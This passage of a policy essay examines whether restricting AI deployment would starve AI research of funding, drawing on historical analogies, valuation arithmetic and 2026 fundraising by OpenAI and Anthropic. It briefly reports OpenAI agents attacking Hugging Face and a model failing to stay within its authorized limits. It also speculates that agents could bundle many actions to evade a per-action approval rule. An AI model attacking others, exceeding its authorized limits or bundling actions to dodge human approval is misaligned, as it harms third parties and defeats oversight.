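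Europe has since fallen behind. European Scientist's *The place of Europe in the new plant breeding landscape* finds it far behind China and the United States in patents on CRISPR, a precise method of editing genes. Yet Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the two scientists who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, was working in Sweden when they published the method in 2012. She is a microbiologist who was studying bacteria, and the rule about what farmers could plant did not stop her research.

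Restrictions can also last a long time, which matters if developers might try to wait out a rule. The European Parliament did not adopt lighter rules for gene-edited plants until 2026, and these cover only plants whose changes conventional breeding could have produced. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that the rules will apply two years after entering into force. More heavily modified plants stay under the old rules.

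### The ban on supersonic flight over land

The US ban on supersonic civil flight over the country is the best example of a restriction that may have held back a technology worldwide. The Federal Aviation Administration imposed it in 1973 because of sonic booms. It covered every manufacturer and closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles. Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, entered service in 1976, but airlines flew only 14 of them. No airliner has flown faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003.

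Congress stopped funding Boeing's own supersonic airliner in March 1971, two years before the ban took effect and before Boeing had finished a prototype. The US government had been paying most of the development costs, and the project was cancelled. Critics in Congress objected to the cost as well as the noise. The ban did not cause the cancellation, although the regulator had proposed it in 1970 and everyone involved knew the plane might be confined to ocean routes. Pan Am and TWA dropped their options on Concorde in January 1973, also before the ban took effect. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and the oil shock that autumn made this a far bigger disadvantage.

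So the ban probably mattered most afterward, by discouraging new attempts. NASA worked with Boeing on a 300-seat supersonic airliner through the 1990s and ended the program in 1999, after Boeing put off any plan to build it. The start-up Aerion designed a supersonic business jet and closed in 2021 when it ran out of money. It's hard to separate the ban's effect from the economics, because a plane that could use overland routes would have spread its development cost over more sales.

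Knowledge of supersonic flight kept advancing despite the civil ban. The ban did not cover air forces, which kept buying supersonic fighters. To address the problem the ban had created, NASA designed the X-59 to turn the sonic boom into a quiet thump, and first flew it in October 2025. That June, President Trump had told the regulator to repeal the ban. Restricting a use can lead researchers to look for ways to satisfy or avoid the restriction, and a limit on AI agents would do the same. If the law required a person to approve every action, developers would have good reason to build agents that pack fifty actions into one.

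Governments also kept building after the customers had gone. Britain wanted to leave the Concorde project in 1964, but its treaty with France had no exit clause. The Soviet Union put its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, into passenger service in 1977 and withdrew it after seven months.

### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country. It could still test in California with a person behind the wheel.

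Cruise had hardly any revenue to lose from the suspension. General Motors had been funding the company based on a forecast that it would earn $50 billion a year by 2030. General Motors cut Cruise's budget, and Cruise dismissed about a quarter of its staff that December. A year later General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

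The sequence fits the funding argument well, since a deployment restriction led to the end of a research program within 14 months. But the restriction may only have hastened that end, because car companies were already tiring of the expense. Ford and Volkswagen had shut down their own driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in October 2022, though no regulator had suspended its permits.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, kept its permits and its funding. It raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, two months before General Motors gave up on Cruise, and by spring 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week. Cruise's collapse removed a competitor, and Waymo kept its lead. It is unclear whether Waymo would have moved faster if Cruise had still been competing with it.

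### What carries over to AI

The most relevant lesson is that a restriction's effect depends on how many developers it covers. Europe's crop rules and California's suspension of Cruise seriously damaged a region and a company, but developers outside their reach carried on. The American supersonic ban applied to every company that wanted to sell in an irreplaceable market, and the frontier of civil aviation went backward. An AI rule that bound every developer selling to American customers would resemble the supersonic ban more than the other two. A rule that bound one developer would probably hand its customers to a rival, as the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic threatened to do.

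Unlike these products, AI is useful for nearly everything. A drug company can't sell a failed arthritis pill as an antibiotic, except by luck, and an airline could not do much with a supersonic jet restricted to ocean routes. But a developer barred from selling therapy can sell the same model to accountants. The elasticities from drug research measure how work on one disease responds when its market changes, and there is no separate frontier model for therapy whose budget a company could cut. Narrow bans on AI therefore look weaker than the drug studies would suggest. Those studies are a better match for a strict limit on agents, which would affect a large part of what companies pay for.

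AI developers can also use models they are not allowed to sell. Cruise got no benefit from taxis kept off public roads, and it needed driverless miles on those roads to show that its cars were safe.

The timing of investment could make AI research either more or less sensitive to restrictions than drug research. Drug research reflects sales expected a decade or two ahead, so a temporary rule should barely affect it. An AI model is out of date within months, so even a short restriction could spoil the return on a particular model. But developers' long contracts for data centers depend less on current sales than on forecasts like General Motors' $50 billion forecast for robotaxis. General Motors wanted robotaxis only for the profit they might bring, and it quickly stopped funding them when it no longer believed the forecast.

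Governments may have a military need for AI. Britain, France and the Soviet Union built supersonic airliners largely for prestige, and the airliners could not help them win a war. The United States gained from Europe's caution about genetically modified crops without having to do anything, and a country that left AI unrestricted while its rivals held back might gain in the same way.

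## Whether private capital would replace the lost revenue

A developer that loses sales to a restriction can sell shares or borrow to cover the gap, but only if investors and lenders still expect large profits under the restriction. General Motors made a similar judgment about Cruise's driverless taxis, which it stopped funding once it no longer believed the forecast that they would earn $50 billion a year.

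### What investors pay for

A shareholder owns a part of a company's future profits, and at a young company nearly all the profits are still to come. In the simplest model, profits grow at a steady rate forever, and the company is worth

**next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)**

The required return is the yearly gain that investors demand for the risk they take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer will make $10 billion next year, that its profits grow 8 percent a year, and that investors require 12 percent. The company is then worth $250 billion. A restriction could change that figure in several ways:

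| What investors expect from the rule | Value of the company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $250 billion | |
| It takes 14 percent of profit for two years | $247.5 billion | −1 percent |
| It takes 14 percent of profit for good | $215 billion | −14 percent |
| It takes nothing at first, but growth slows from 8 to 6 percent | $167 billion | −33 percent |

The order of the rows is informative even though no company grows at 8 percent forever and a developer with large fixed costs would lose a bigger share of its profit than of its sales. Investors can almost ignore a rule that they expect to lapse in two years, and they would gladly lend the company enough to get through it. A permanent rule does far more damage, and a rule that closes off the part of the market where they expected growth does the most. This gives supporters of the funding argument a reason to prefer limiting agents,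 which OpenAI and Anthropic are counting on for growth, and to avoid rules with an expiry date.

Investors also react before a law passes. If a rule would halve a company's value and they see a 10 percent chance of it, they will pay about 5 percent less for the shares today. If the odds rise to 30 percent, the price falls by roughly another 10 percent, before the rule has restricted any sales. A credible campaign for restrictions could therefore raise developers' cost of capital by itself. Most of a law's effect on the share price has usually happened by the time the law comes into force.

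Some rules would make the leading developers more attractive to investors. If a license costs $500 million, OpenAI can pay for it and a start-up can't, so OpenAI may gain customers.

### Selling shares at a lower price

A lower valuation makes new money more expensive, because the company has to give up a larger part of itself for the same amount. The part it gives up is

**new money ÷ (value before the new money + new money)**

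At the end of September OpenAI was in early talks to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, not counting the new money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). Raising $30 billion at that valuation would have meant selling about 2 percent of the company. If a restriction had halved the valuation to $700 billion, OpenAI would have had to sell about 4 percent to raise the same amount. Its owners would have disliked giving up the larger share, but that would hardly have stopped them from raising the money.

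If OpenAI sold shares to cover its whole cash burn through 2030, which projections put near $280 billion, it would have to issue one new share for every five that exist. If the company were worth half as much, it would have to issue two for every five. The new investors would own 17 percent of the company in the first case and 29 percent in the second.

Even the larger of these stakes is conceivable. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, selling about 14 percent of itself in a single round. But a restriction that lowers the company's value would also increase the amount it has to raise. If OpenAI lost 14 percent of a $70 billion revenue run rate for four years, it would need up to $39 billion on top of the $122 billion. Raising that total at half the pre-money valuation would mean selling 31 percent of the company.

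The developers also raise money from many of the same investors. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June. Including OpenAI's and Anthropic's private rounds and Anthropic's listing, the three companies raised roughly $420 billion in 2026. Investors could easily cover a moderate loss of revenue at one of them. They would be much less likely to fund every developer's expansion plan at once, at lower prices, just after a law made all the plans less profitable.

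### Why debt is less forgiving

A company must repay its lenders on a fixed date, but it owes nothing to shareholders who lose money because they paid too much for their shares. Lenders also gain nothing extra if the company does very well, so they care mainly about the chance that it fails.

If a lender expects to recover nothing from a failed developer, and the developer has a 5 percent chance of failing during a one-year loan, the lender must charge about 5.3 percent interest to break even. If a restriction raises that chance to 20 percent, the break-even rate is 25 percent. A shareholder can accept the same odds if success would triple the value of the shares, because an 80 percent chance of tripling returns 2.4 times the investment on average. So a restriction could shut a developer out of the loan market while investors still bought its shares.

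Missing a financial target in a loan agreement can also turn a small shortfall into a large one. A developer might have $100 billion of revenue, $60 billion of compute bills it can't cancel, $10 billion of payments on an $80 billion loan, and $25 billion of other costs, which leaves $5 billion. A rule that removed 14 percent of its sales would leave it $9 billion short, which it could raise by selling shares. But loan agreements often let the lender demand full repayment if the borrower's cash falls below an agreed level. The developer would then need $79 billion, which is the $9 billion shortfall plus the $80 billion loan, minus the $10 billion of payments it had already budgeted. Its lower sales would make that money harder to raise.

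Anthropic's warning to investors covers most of the financial steps in the funding argument. Its revenue depends mostly on customer usage while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth than expected could strain its cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's summary of the filing, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

While a company's value rises, holders of its convertible notes want shares, and the company never has to repay the money. If its value collapses, they may want repayment instead. Anthropic's own notes now pose little risk to it, since Mowshowitz describes them as already converted in practice. A private developer that issued convertible notes shortly before a restriction would be in a much weaker position.

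Compute commitments work like debt. Anthropic's had risen to $900.9 billion by 10 November, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), a client note from the investment firm AdValorem, classes about $213.8 billion of this as arrangements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions before they start. If that is right, Anthropic could drop almost a quarter of its commitments, probably starting with the newest capacity, but would still owe nearly $690 billion.

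Companies that build data centers for AI developers do much of the borrowing for AI. They borrow against long contracts with a developer, and lenders make the loans because they trust the developer to pay. If a restriction made lenders doubt that Anthropic could pay, its builders would face higher interest rates and some data centers would not be built. That would slow Anthropic's growth even if it had borrowed nothing itself.

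### Why the money might run out

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, lists investment that fails to earn revenue among the factors that could slow AI progress. Investors have been uneasy about this for most of the year. Analysts cite pressure from borrowing costs, falling equipment values, negative cash flow and uncertain returns (Mawson, 2026, *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms*). Restrictions would add to these doubts, so even a modest rule might have a large effect if it came at a bad time.

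Another weakness is that some of the biggest investors are also suppliers. Chip and cloud companies bought the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately alongside its listing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is more than a third of the $70.7 billion in bills Anthropic had due the following year, many of them payable to the same companies. A supplier whose investment comes back as sales risks less than an ordinary shareholder and has more reason to keep investing while sales grow.

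A restriction would hurt both the developer and the suppliers that invest in it. Fewer customers would mean smaller chip orders, so the suppliers would have less profit to invest just when the developer needed more. Their stakes would also lose value. Amazon and Google each owned more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the listing price. If Anthropic's value halved, Google's parent, Alphabet, would lose at least $50 billion on paper, equal to almost 40 percent of its 2025 operating profit. Its shareholders might then want it to stop adding to the stake.

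The suppliers do have one strong reason to keep paying. Once a cloud company has built a data center for Anthropic, most of the cost is sunk, and the building earns nothing if it sits empty. The company may lose less by accepting shares in place of some of the rent, or by postponing the bills, than by letting Anthropic fail. This would keep the existing chips running but would not pay for new ones.

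### Why it might keep coming

Alphabet's and Meta's accounts show that they can pay for research out of advertising income, which a restriction on selling AI would not affect. Their founders have voting control, so shareholders who think the spending is wasteful can sell their shares but cannot outvote them.

Anthropic copied part of this arrangement. Its seven co-founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, through a special class of shares with no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with no financial interest in the company, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, so public shareholders cannot replace the board to stop the spending. They can still refuse to buy new shares, but Anthropic has about $237 billion in hand or on its way after the listing and may not need to sell more for some time.

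Fear of falling behind also gives AI companies a reason to keep funding research. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warnings to investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models and that many of its rivals have far greater financial resources. A company in that position would cut almost anything before it cut research. An industry-wide restriction would not remove this fear, because the company with the best model would still win most of the permitted business. But if that business became small enough, winning it might not be worth the cost of developing the best model.

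The market shock of January 2025 is the usual example of how hard it is to deter the AI industry from spending. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released a model that rivaled the best American ones, and said that the final training run for the underlying model had cost less than $6 million. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips than they had assumed.

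The companies buying the chips did not slow their spending. Within about two weeks, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had announced plans to spend roughly $320 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and they spent more than $400 billion. Nvidia's shares passed their old peak that summer.

The response to the January 2025 sell-off is good evidence that companies don't cut research budgets over one bad day on the stock market. It is much weaker evidence about restrictions, because investors were reacting to news that AI might be cheap to build. Executives defended their spending by saying that cheaper AI can attract more buyers. That defense would not work under a sales ban, which removes buyers.

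### OpenAI's pauses and its autumn fundraising

OpenAI held back its own models in 2026, which gives some idea of how investors treat a developer that slows down. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press, it had paused training of its latest models again by 25 September. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

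Two days later, OpenAI was reported to be seeking $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Bloomberg had earlier reported $1.2 trillion, so OpenAI raised its asking price during the weeks of its pauses. But an asking price shows what the seller hopes to get, and these talks had begun before the last pause.

Investors paid a lower price. By late October CNBC put the valuation at $1.25 trillion before the new money, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026). That was 11 percent below the September figure but 47 percent above March's. In November OpenAI closed on a first $11 billion at that valuation, with the full round to total at most $20 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes the smaller goal to the fall in AI stocks.

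| OpenAI's 2026 fundraising | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Closed in March | $122 billion | $852 billion, including the new money |
| Sought, late September | $30 billion or more | $1.4 trillion |
| Sought, late October | Up to $30 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| First part closed, November | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion |

The pauses could have contributed to the price cut, but so could October's slide in technology shares, the delay to OpenAI's listing, or ordinary negotiation. The table doesn't show which of these mattered, and OpenAI has no public share price that would show how investors reacted on the day of each announcement. If lenders lost confidence, interest rates would rise on new loans to OpenAI or to the companies building its data centers.

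Despite several pauses and a shelved flagship, investors in October valued the company far above its March price, though its revenue had also grown very fast in the meantime. This gives some support to skeptics of the funding argument, but a pause in training does not reduce sales of the models a company already has. The investors were judging a company that was spending less on some of its research and selling more than ever. A deployment restriction would reduce sales without itself reducing research spending.

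The $11 billion is also small next to what OpenAI raised in March. At a $70 billion run rate, it would replace about one year of the sales lost to a 14 percent restriction, and the full $20 billion would replace about two years.

### The fall in AI stocks after the midterms

The closest thing to a test of how investors respond to the prospect of regulation came in November 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and several governorships on Tuesday the 3rd. Shares rose on Wednesday, but on Thursday the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, fell more than 5 percent and over $2 trillion of market value disappeared, according to KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026). David Busch, chief investment officer of Trajan Wealth, cited fears of more AI regulation and of a pushback against data centers.

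Most of the fear was about data centers. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, had promised a moratorium on building new ones. About 40 percent of planned US data-center capacity is in states where newly elected Democratic governors have promised to stop or pause construction, according to data from the market intelligence company Cleanview cited in Hindustan Times' *How Democrats' US midterm victory triggered a global tech stock rout*. UBS analysts thought construction pauses might threaten around 30 percent of the capacity due to open in 2028. These measures limit the supply of compute, so they are much closer to the data-center ban that Leahy and Alfour rejected than to a rule about who may use AI agents.

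The voters' motives were partly the ones that supporters of deployment restrictions hope to draw on. In an NBC exit poll cited by Mawson, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, while under 1 percent in the Fox poll named an AI-related worry unprompted. The wording probably explains much of the gap, since more people will say they care about AI when they are asked about it by name.

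Economists use event studies to measure how much news moved a share price. They estimate how the share would have moved without the news, usually from its past relationship to the whole market, and subtract that from the actual change to get the abnormal return. In the week of the election, the main index of chipmakers fell 12.75 percent and the Nasdaq fell 3.99 percent. If chip stocks normally move one and a half times as much as the Nasdaq, they should have fallen about 6 percent, and the remaining fall of nearly 7 points would be due to bad news specific to chips.

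That rough estimate uses the Nasdaq as its benchmark, which understates the effect because chipmakers are a large part of the index and it fell for the same reason as the shares under study. The effect is also hard to separate from other events. Global chip stocks had already fallen 20 percent from their peak before the vote, and Amazon, Intel and Alphabet had reported disappointing results the week before. The one-day fall on Thursday, however, overstates the effect, since the Nasdaq recovered about 1.6 percent over the rest of the week.

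A change in share prices also reflects both how likely investors think a rule is and how much harm they think it would do, so the price alone isn't enough to work out either one. If AI shares fell 6 percent because investors thought a building freeze had become 20 percentage points more likely, they expected a freeze to cut the companies' value by 30 percent. If they thought it had become 60 points more likely, the same fall means they expected a cut of 10 percent.

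Even so, the episode supports part of the argument for restrictions. Technology companies lost about $2 trillion in market value in a day over rules that no legislature had passed, some of them only promised by governors who had not yet taken office. OpenAI then raised less than it had wanted. If the threat of regulation can temporarily reduce valuations and fundraising, a sustained threat might reduce them for longer.

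### What Anthropic told investors about regulation

Anthropic spends 93 of the 335 pages of its prospectus on risks to its business, while SpaceX spent 38, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The length is a poor guide to how worried Anthropic is. Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company failed to mention, so its lawyers list everything, and they don't have to say how likely each risk is. The useful part is how Anthropic expects regulation to affect its finances.

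Anthropic warns that a serious accident involving any developer's frontier model could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business," even if its own models did no harm. Investors can't reduce this risk by picking a more careful company, so their only option is to own fewer AI shares, which makes money scarcer for every developer.

Anthropic also expects trouble over the supply of compute. It cites public controversy over the land, water and power that data centers use, and says new requirements or charges could hurt its ability to do business. It listed this risk a week before the election, which then made the risk a reason for investors to sell.

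The third route is through customers and insurers. Anthropic says customers worried by its dispute with the Pentagon could delay purchases and demand extra protections in their contracts. Nolan also quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the cost of a catastrophic AI accident. If insurers will not take on that risk, shareholders bear it. A law that made developers liable for more kinds of harm would then raise the return investors demand, even if no one ever won a large claim.

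David Hsu, a Wharton business professor, told CBS News that Anthropic is "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while conceding that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Investors had read about that tension and the regulatory risks before they decided what to pay.

### The listing

In early October people were discussing a value of $2 trillion for Anthropic. The price moved considerably before the shares began trading. Some published figures include only existing shares, while others add those promised to employees. The table includes both throughout, and its values for the price range and the first day's close are calculated from the share price.

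| Date | What happened | Implied value |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | Early discussions | $2 trillion |
| 2 November | Investors' advice to Anthropic | $1.5–1.6 trillion |
| After the election | Potential buyers' discussions | $1.2–1.3 trillion |
| 10 November | Price range of $70 to $78 a share | $1.27–1.41 trillion |
| 18 November | Final price of $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November | Close of just over $97 | About $1.75 trillion |

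The first reduction in valuation came before the election. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* relays a Wall Street Journal report that large investors had asked for it. They cited political backlash to data centers, but also choppy markets, how much AI stock they already owned, and doubts about when companies such as Amazon and Meta would show profits from AI. Anthropic's slowing growth, disclosed the same day, gave them another reason for concern.

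The second reduction followed the election, and most of it was reversed within two weeks. Anthropic sold 980 million shares, up from a planned 825 million, at a price above its range. Buyers paid $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June before its banks sold extra shares. Anthropic's shares then closed 17 percent above the offering price on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors would hardly have bought at these prices if they had concluded that regulation would shut Anthropic out of its market.

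The episode also shows that a company in this position gives up little by selling shares at a lower valuation. Anthropic issued about 956 million new shares at $83. At the $2 trillion valuation discussed in October, it could have raised the same money by selling 717 million shares at about $111 each. The 25 percent drop in value therefore required roughly 239 million extra shares, or 1.3 percent of the company. Together, the listing and the private sale raised about $105 billion, more than 16 times the yearly margin that Anthropic would lose to a strict limit on agents.

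Buyers of the shares also heard a promise that should have worried anyone counting on Anthropic to move fast. Hindustan Times reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei said Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident they were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Investors may have taken this as reassurance that the company would avoid the kind of accident that brings in regulators. They may also have given it little weight. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow its own progress unless the whole industry does, and an industry-wide slowdown would leave Anthropic's market position intact.

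The first day's price may be an unreliable guide. Anthropic sold only about 7 percent of its existing shares to the public, and a small supply can push a price up. Most earlier shareholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell, although holders of some 3.6 billion shares can sell sooner. Far more shares will be on the market by next May. Analysts' estimates range from $92, which Morningstar considers fair, to a two-year target of $155 at Melius Research.

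The buyers were also betting on a market that is still almost entirely open. The new Congress had not yet taken its seats, and no law had restricted what businesses may do with AI agents. The buyers may have judged that such a law was unlikely, or that Anthropic could earn enough without the part of the market it closed. If they were relying mainly on the law being unlikely, the share price would fall sharply when a strict law began to look likely, and Anthropic would find it harder to raise money just as its largest bills came due. Because developers pay their researchers partly in shares, a lower price would also force Anthropic to issue more shares or replace them with cash that could have bought compute.

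## Whether governments would pay instead

If private investors held back, a developer could still ask a government for money. Governments can buy AI services, fund or part-own a company directly, lend to it or guarantee its loans, or invest through a state-owned fund. Some of these kinds of support fund training runs, while others mostly fund buildings, chips and power plants.

### Purchases

US federal agencies have committed $7.2 billion to AI contracts in 2026, according to *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026). The paper puts the contracts' potential value at $91.8 billion, about $90 billion of it at the Defense Department. Its 2024 figure of $355 million looks like an error, because the 966 percent growth it reports only fits the 2024 figure of $675 million in IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*.

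The potential value of a government agreement is the maximum an agency can spend under it, and the agency may spend less. Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026) describes two Army agreements, worth up to $10 billion with the software company Palantir and up to $20 billion with the weapons maker Anduril. Anduril's president said of his company's agreement, "There's no money attached to it."

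Frontier developers have much smaller contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain, reports that the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. The contracts pay for prototypes of military tools, not for training new models. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic would take in $200 million in slightly more than a day. The Pentagon can also switch suppliers. By September 2026 it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

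Other governments' purchases are hardly larger. Abu Dhabi budgeted 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) to move its administration onto cloud computing and AI between 2025 and 2027, but most of that buys computing services and software. In China, state buyers can't have paid the developer Zhipu more than its total 2024 revenue of about 312 million yuan ($43 million), which came mainly from installing models on customers' own computers.

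### Direct funding and equity stakes

The Trump administration has taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. By February it had committed about $10 billion to them, including the $8.9 billion it agreed to pay for a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. The other examples CBS lists are mainly mining, metals and chip companies. The Intel investment may eventually lead to more chips, but it doesn't fund AI developers' use of them.

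Proposals for public stakes in AI developers would transfer wealth from the companies to the government. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies give 5 percent of their shares to American public funds (cited in Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Under an earlier version of the idea, OpenAI would have donated its shares (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). At November's valuation, 5 percent of OpenAI is worth about $62 billion, and the company would receive nothing for it.

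The Genesis Mission, the administration's program for AI in science, follows the same pattern. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD are putting in more than $1 billion, while the government was expected to add $100 million, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026).

China's government directly spends far more on AI. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that AI investment in China would reach as much as $98 billion that year, with about $56 billion from the government. Most of this goes into data centers and chips, but some subsidies lower the price of training. Shanghai, for example, announced 600 million yuan ($84 million) of vouchers that companies can spend on computing power. Abu Dhabi pays a government research institute to train the Falcon models, which are much smaller than the leading American ones.

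### Loans and guarantees

Loans have mostly paid for infrastructure too. In November 2025 the US Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. A Saudi state infrastructure fund agreed on outline terms for up to $1.2 billion of financing for data centers built by Humain, the kingdom's AI company. Bank of China promised China's AI supply chain at least 1 trillion yuan, about $137 billion, over five years, partly in loans. That averages about $27 billion a year, shared among model developers, chipmakers, robot makers and many others.

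A loan guarantee could help a struggling developer more than any of these. If the government guaranteed a loan to a developer with a 20 percent chance of failing, the lender could charge an interest rate only slightly above the government's own, instead of the 25 percent in the earlier example. The government would expect to lose about $20 billion for every $100 billion lent. Congress would have to set aside only that much, because US budget rules since 1990 have charged agencies for the expected loss on a loan instead of its full amount.

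In November 2025 Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to finance chips, then withdrew the remark within a day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said this while the industry was booming, and it may not predict what an administration would do if several developers were about to default on contracts with the country's largest technology companies.

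### State-owned investment funds

If governments paid for training, they would most likely do it through sovereign wealth funds, because a developer can spend the money it raises by selling new shares on anything. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The largest published amount that a Gulf investor has put into a single developer is probably Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI in early 2026. MGX has also backed Stargate, OpenAI's venture to build data centers.

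China set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in early 2025. Funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou and Zhuhai put a combined 1.5 billion yuan (about $200 million) into Zhipu that March. The United States has no federal fund of this kind, but President Trump ordered officials in February 2025 to plan one.

A restriction would make a developer's shares less attractive to Gulf state funds and private investors for the same reasons. But Gulf governments also want chips, data centers and influence over a technology they can't build alone, and they can wait decades for a return. If an American law kept a developer out of its home market, a Gulf fund might offer money in exchange for moving some of the work to the Gulf.

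### The developers' plans, Manhattan and Apollo

These sums are small next to what the developers expect to spend. People who expect governments to step in often compare AI with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the moon. Both are small in dollars and large as a share of the economy:

| | Average cost per year, in today's dollars | Share of US output |
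|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $7 billion | 0.4% in its peak year |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $18–21 billion | 0.4% in its peak year |
| Anthropic's purchase commitments to 2030 | $105 billion | 0.3% |
| OpenAI's compute plan to 2030 | $120 billion | 0.4% |
| US investment in AI and data centers, 2026 | $640 billion | 2% |

The first two costs are the totals in TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* divided by the length of each program. Apollo's cost is uncertain because it depends on the inflation adjustment. The Planetary Society's *Artemis vs. Apollo* puts the cost up to the first landing alone at $290 billion in 2025 dollars. The output shares for the two programs come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The last row comes from Roeloffs (2026), *AI Investment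 Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*.

A government that spent the same share of output on AI as the Manhattan Project took in its peak year would spend about $122 billion a year, according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). That would pay for Anthropic's plan or OpenAI's, but not both. Berg and Ho also calculate that NASA's peak share, 0.8 percent of output, would be worth $244 billion today, just enough for both plans. The Congressional Research Service's figures imply that NASA's peak was nearer 0.6 percent, or about $180 billion, which would not be enough for both.

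Replacing the whole industry's investment would be harder. That investment is 2 percent of output, which is five times the Manhattan Project's peak share and about 70 percent of the $917 billion US defense appropriation cited in Lightsource's *Berkeley Agentic AI Summit 2026 takeaways*. Forecasts quoted there show worldwide spending rising from nearly $800 billion this year to $1.3 trillion in 2027.

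### Why a restriction might invite a state project

Some critics of the proposal fear that a government would take over frontier training if companies could no longer afford it. Governments already treat frontier AI as a strategic asset. The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June was an export control, which governments normally use for weapons and sensitive technology. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. Chessen and Martell's *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) supports a national effort but prefers Apollo as the model because it drew on the whole of society. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* argues for giving the Army a leading role. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers a US national project unacceptably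 dangerous, but predicts that governments will become more involved as AI grows in military and economic importance.

The critics add that a smaller commercial market would make it cheaper for a government to take control. This argument is weak if one considers only share prices. At Anthropic's listing value of $1.5 trillion, the $8.9 billion paid for a tenth of Intel would buy 0.6 percent of the company. If a restriction halved Anthropic's value, the same money would buy 1.2 percent. Anthropic would have to lose about 94 percent of its value before $8.9 billion could buy a tenth of it.

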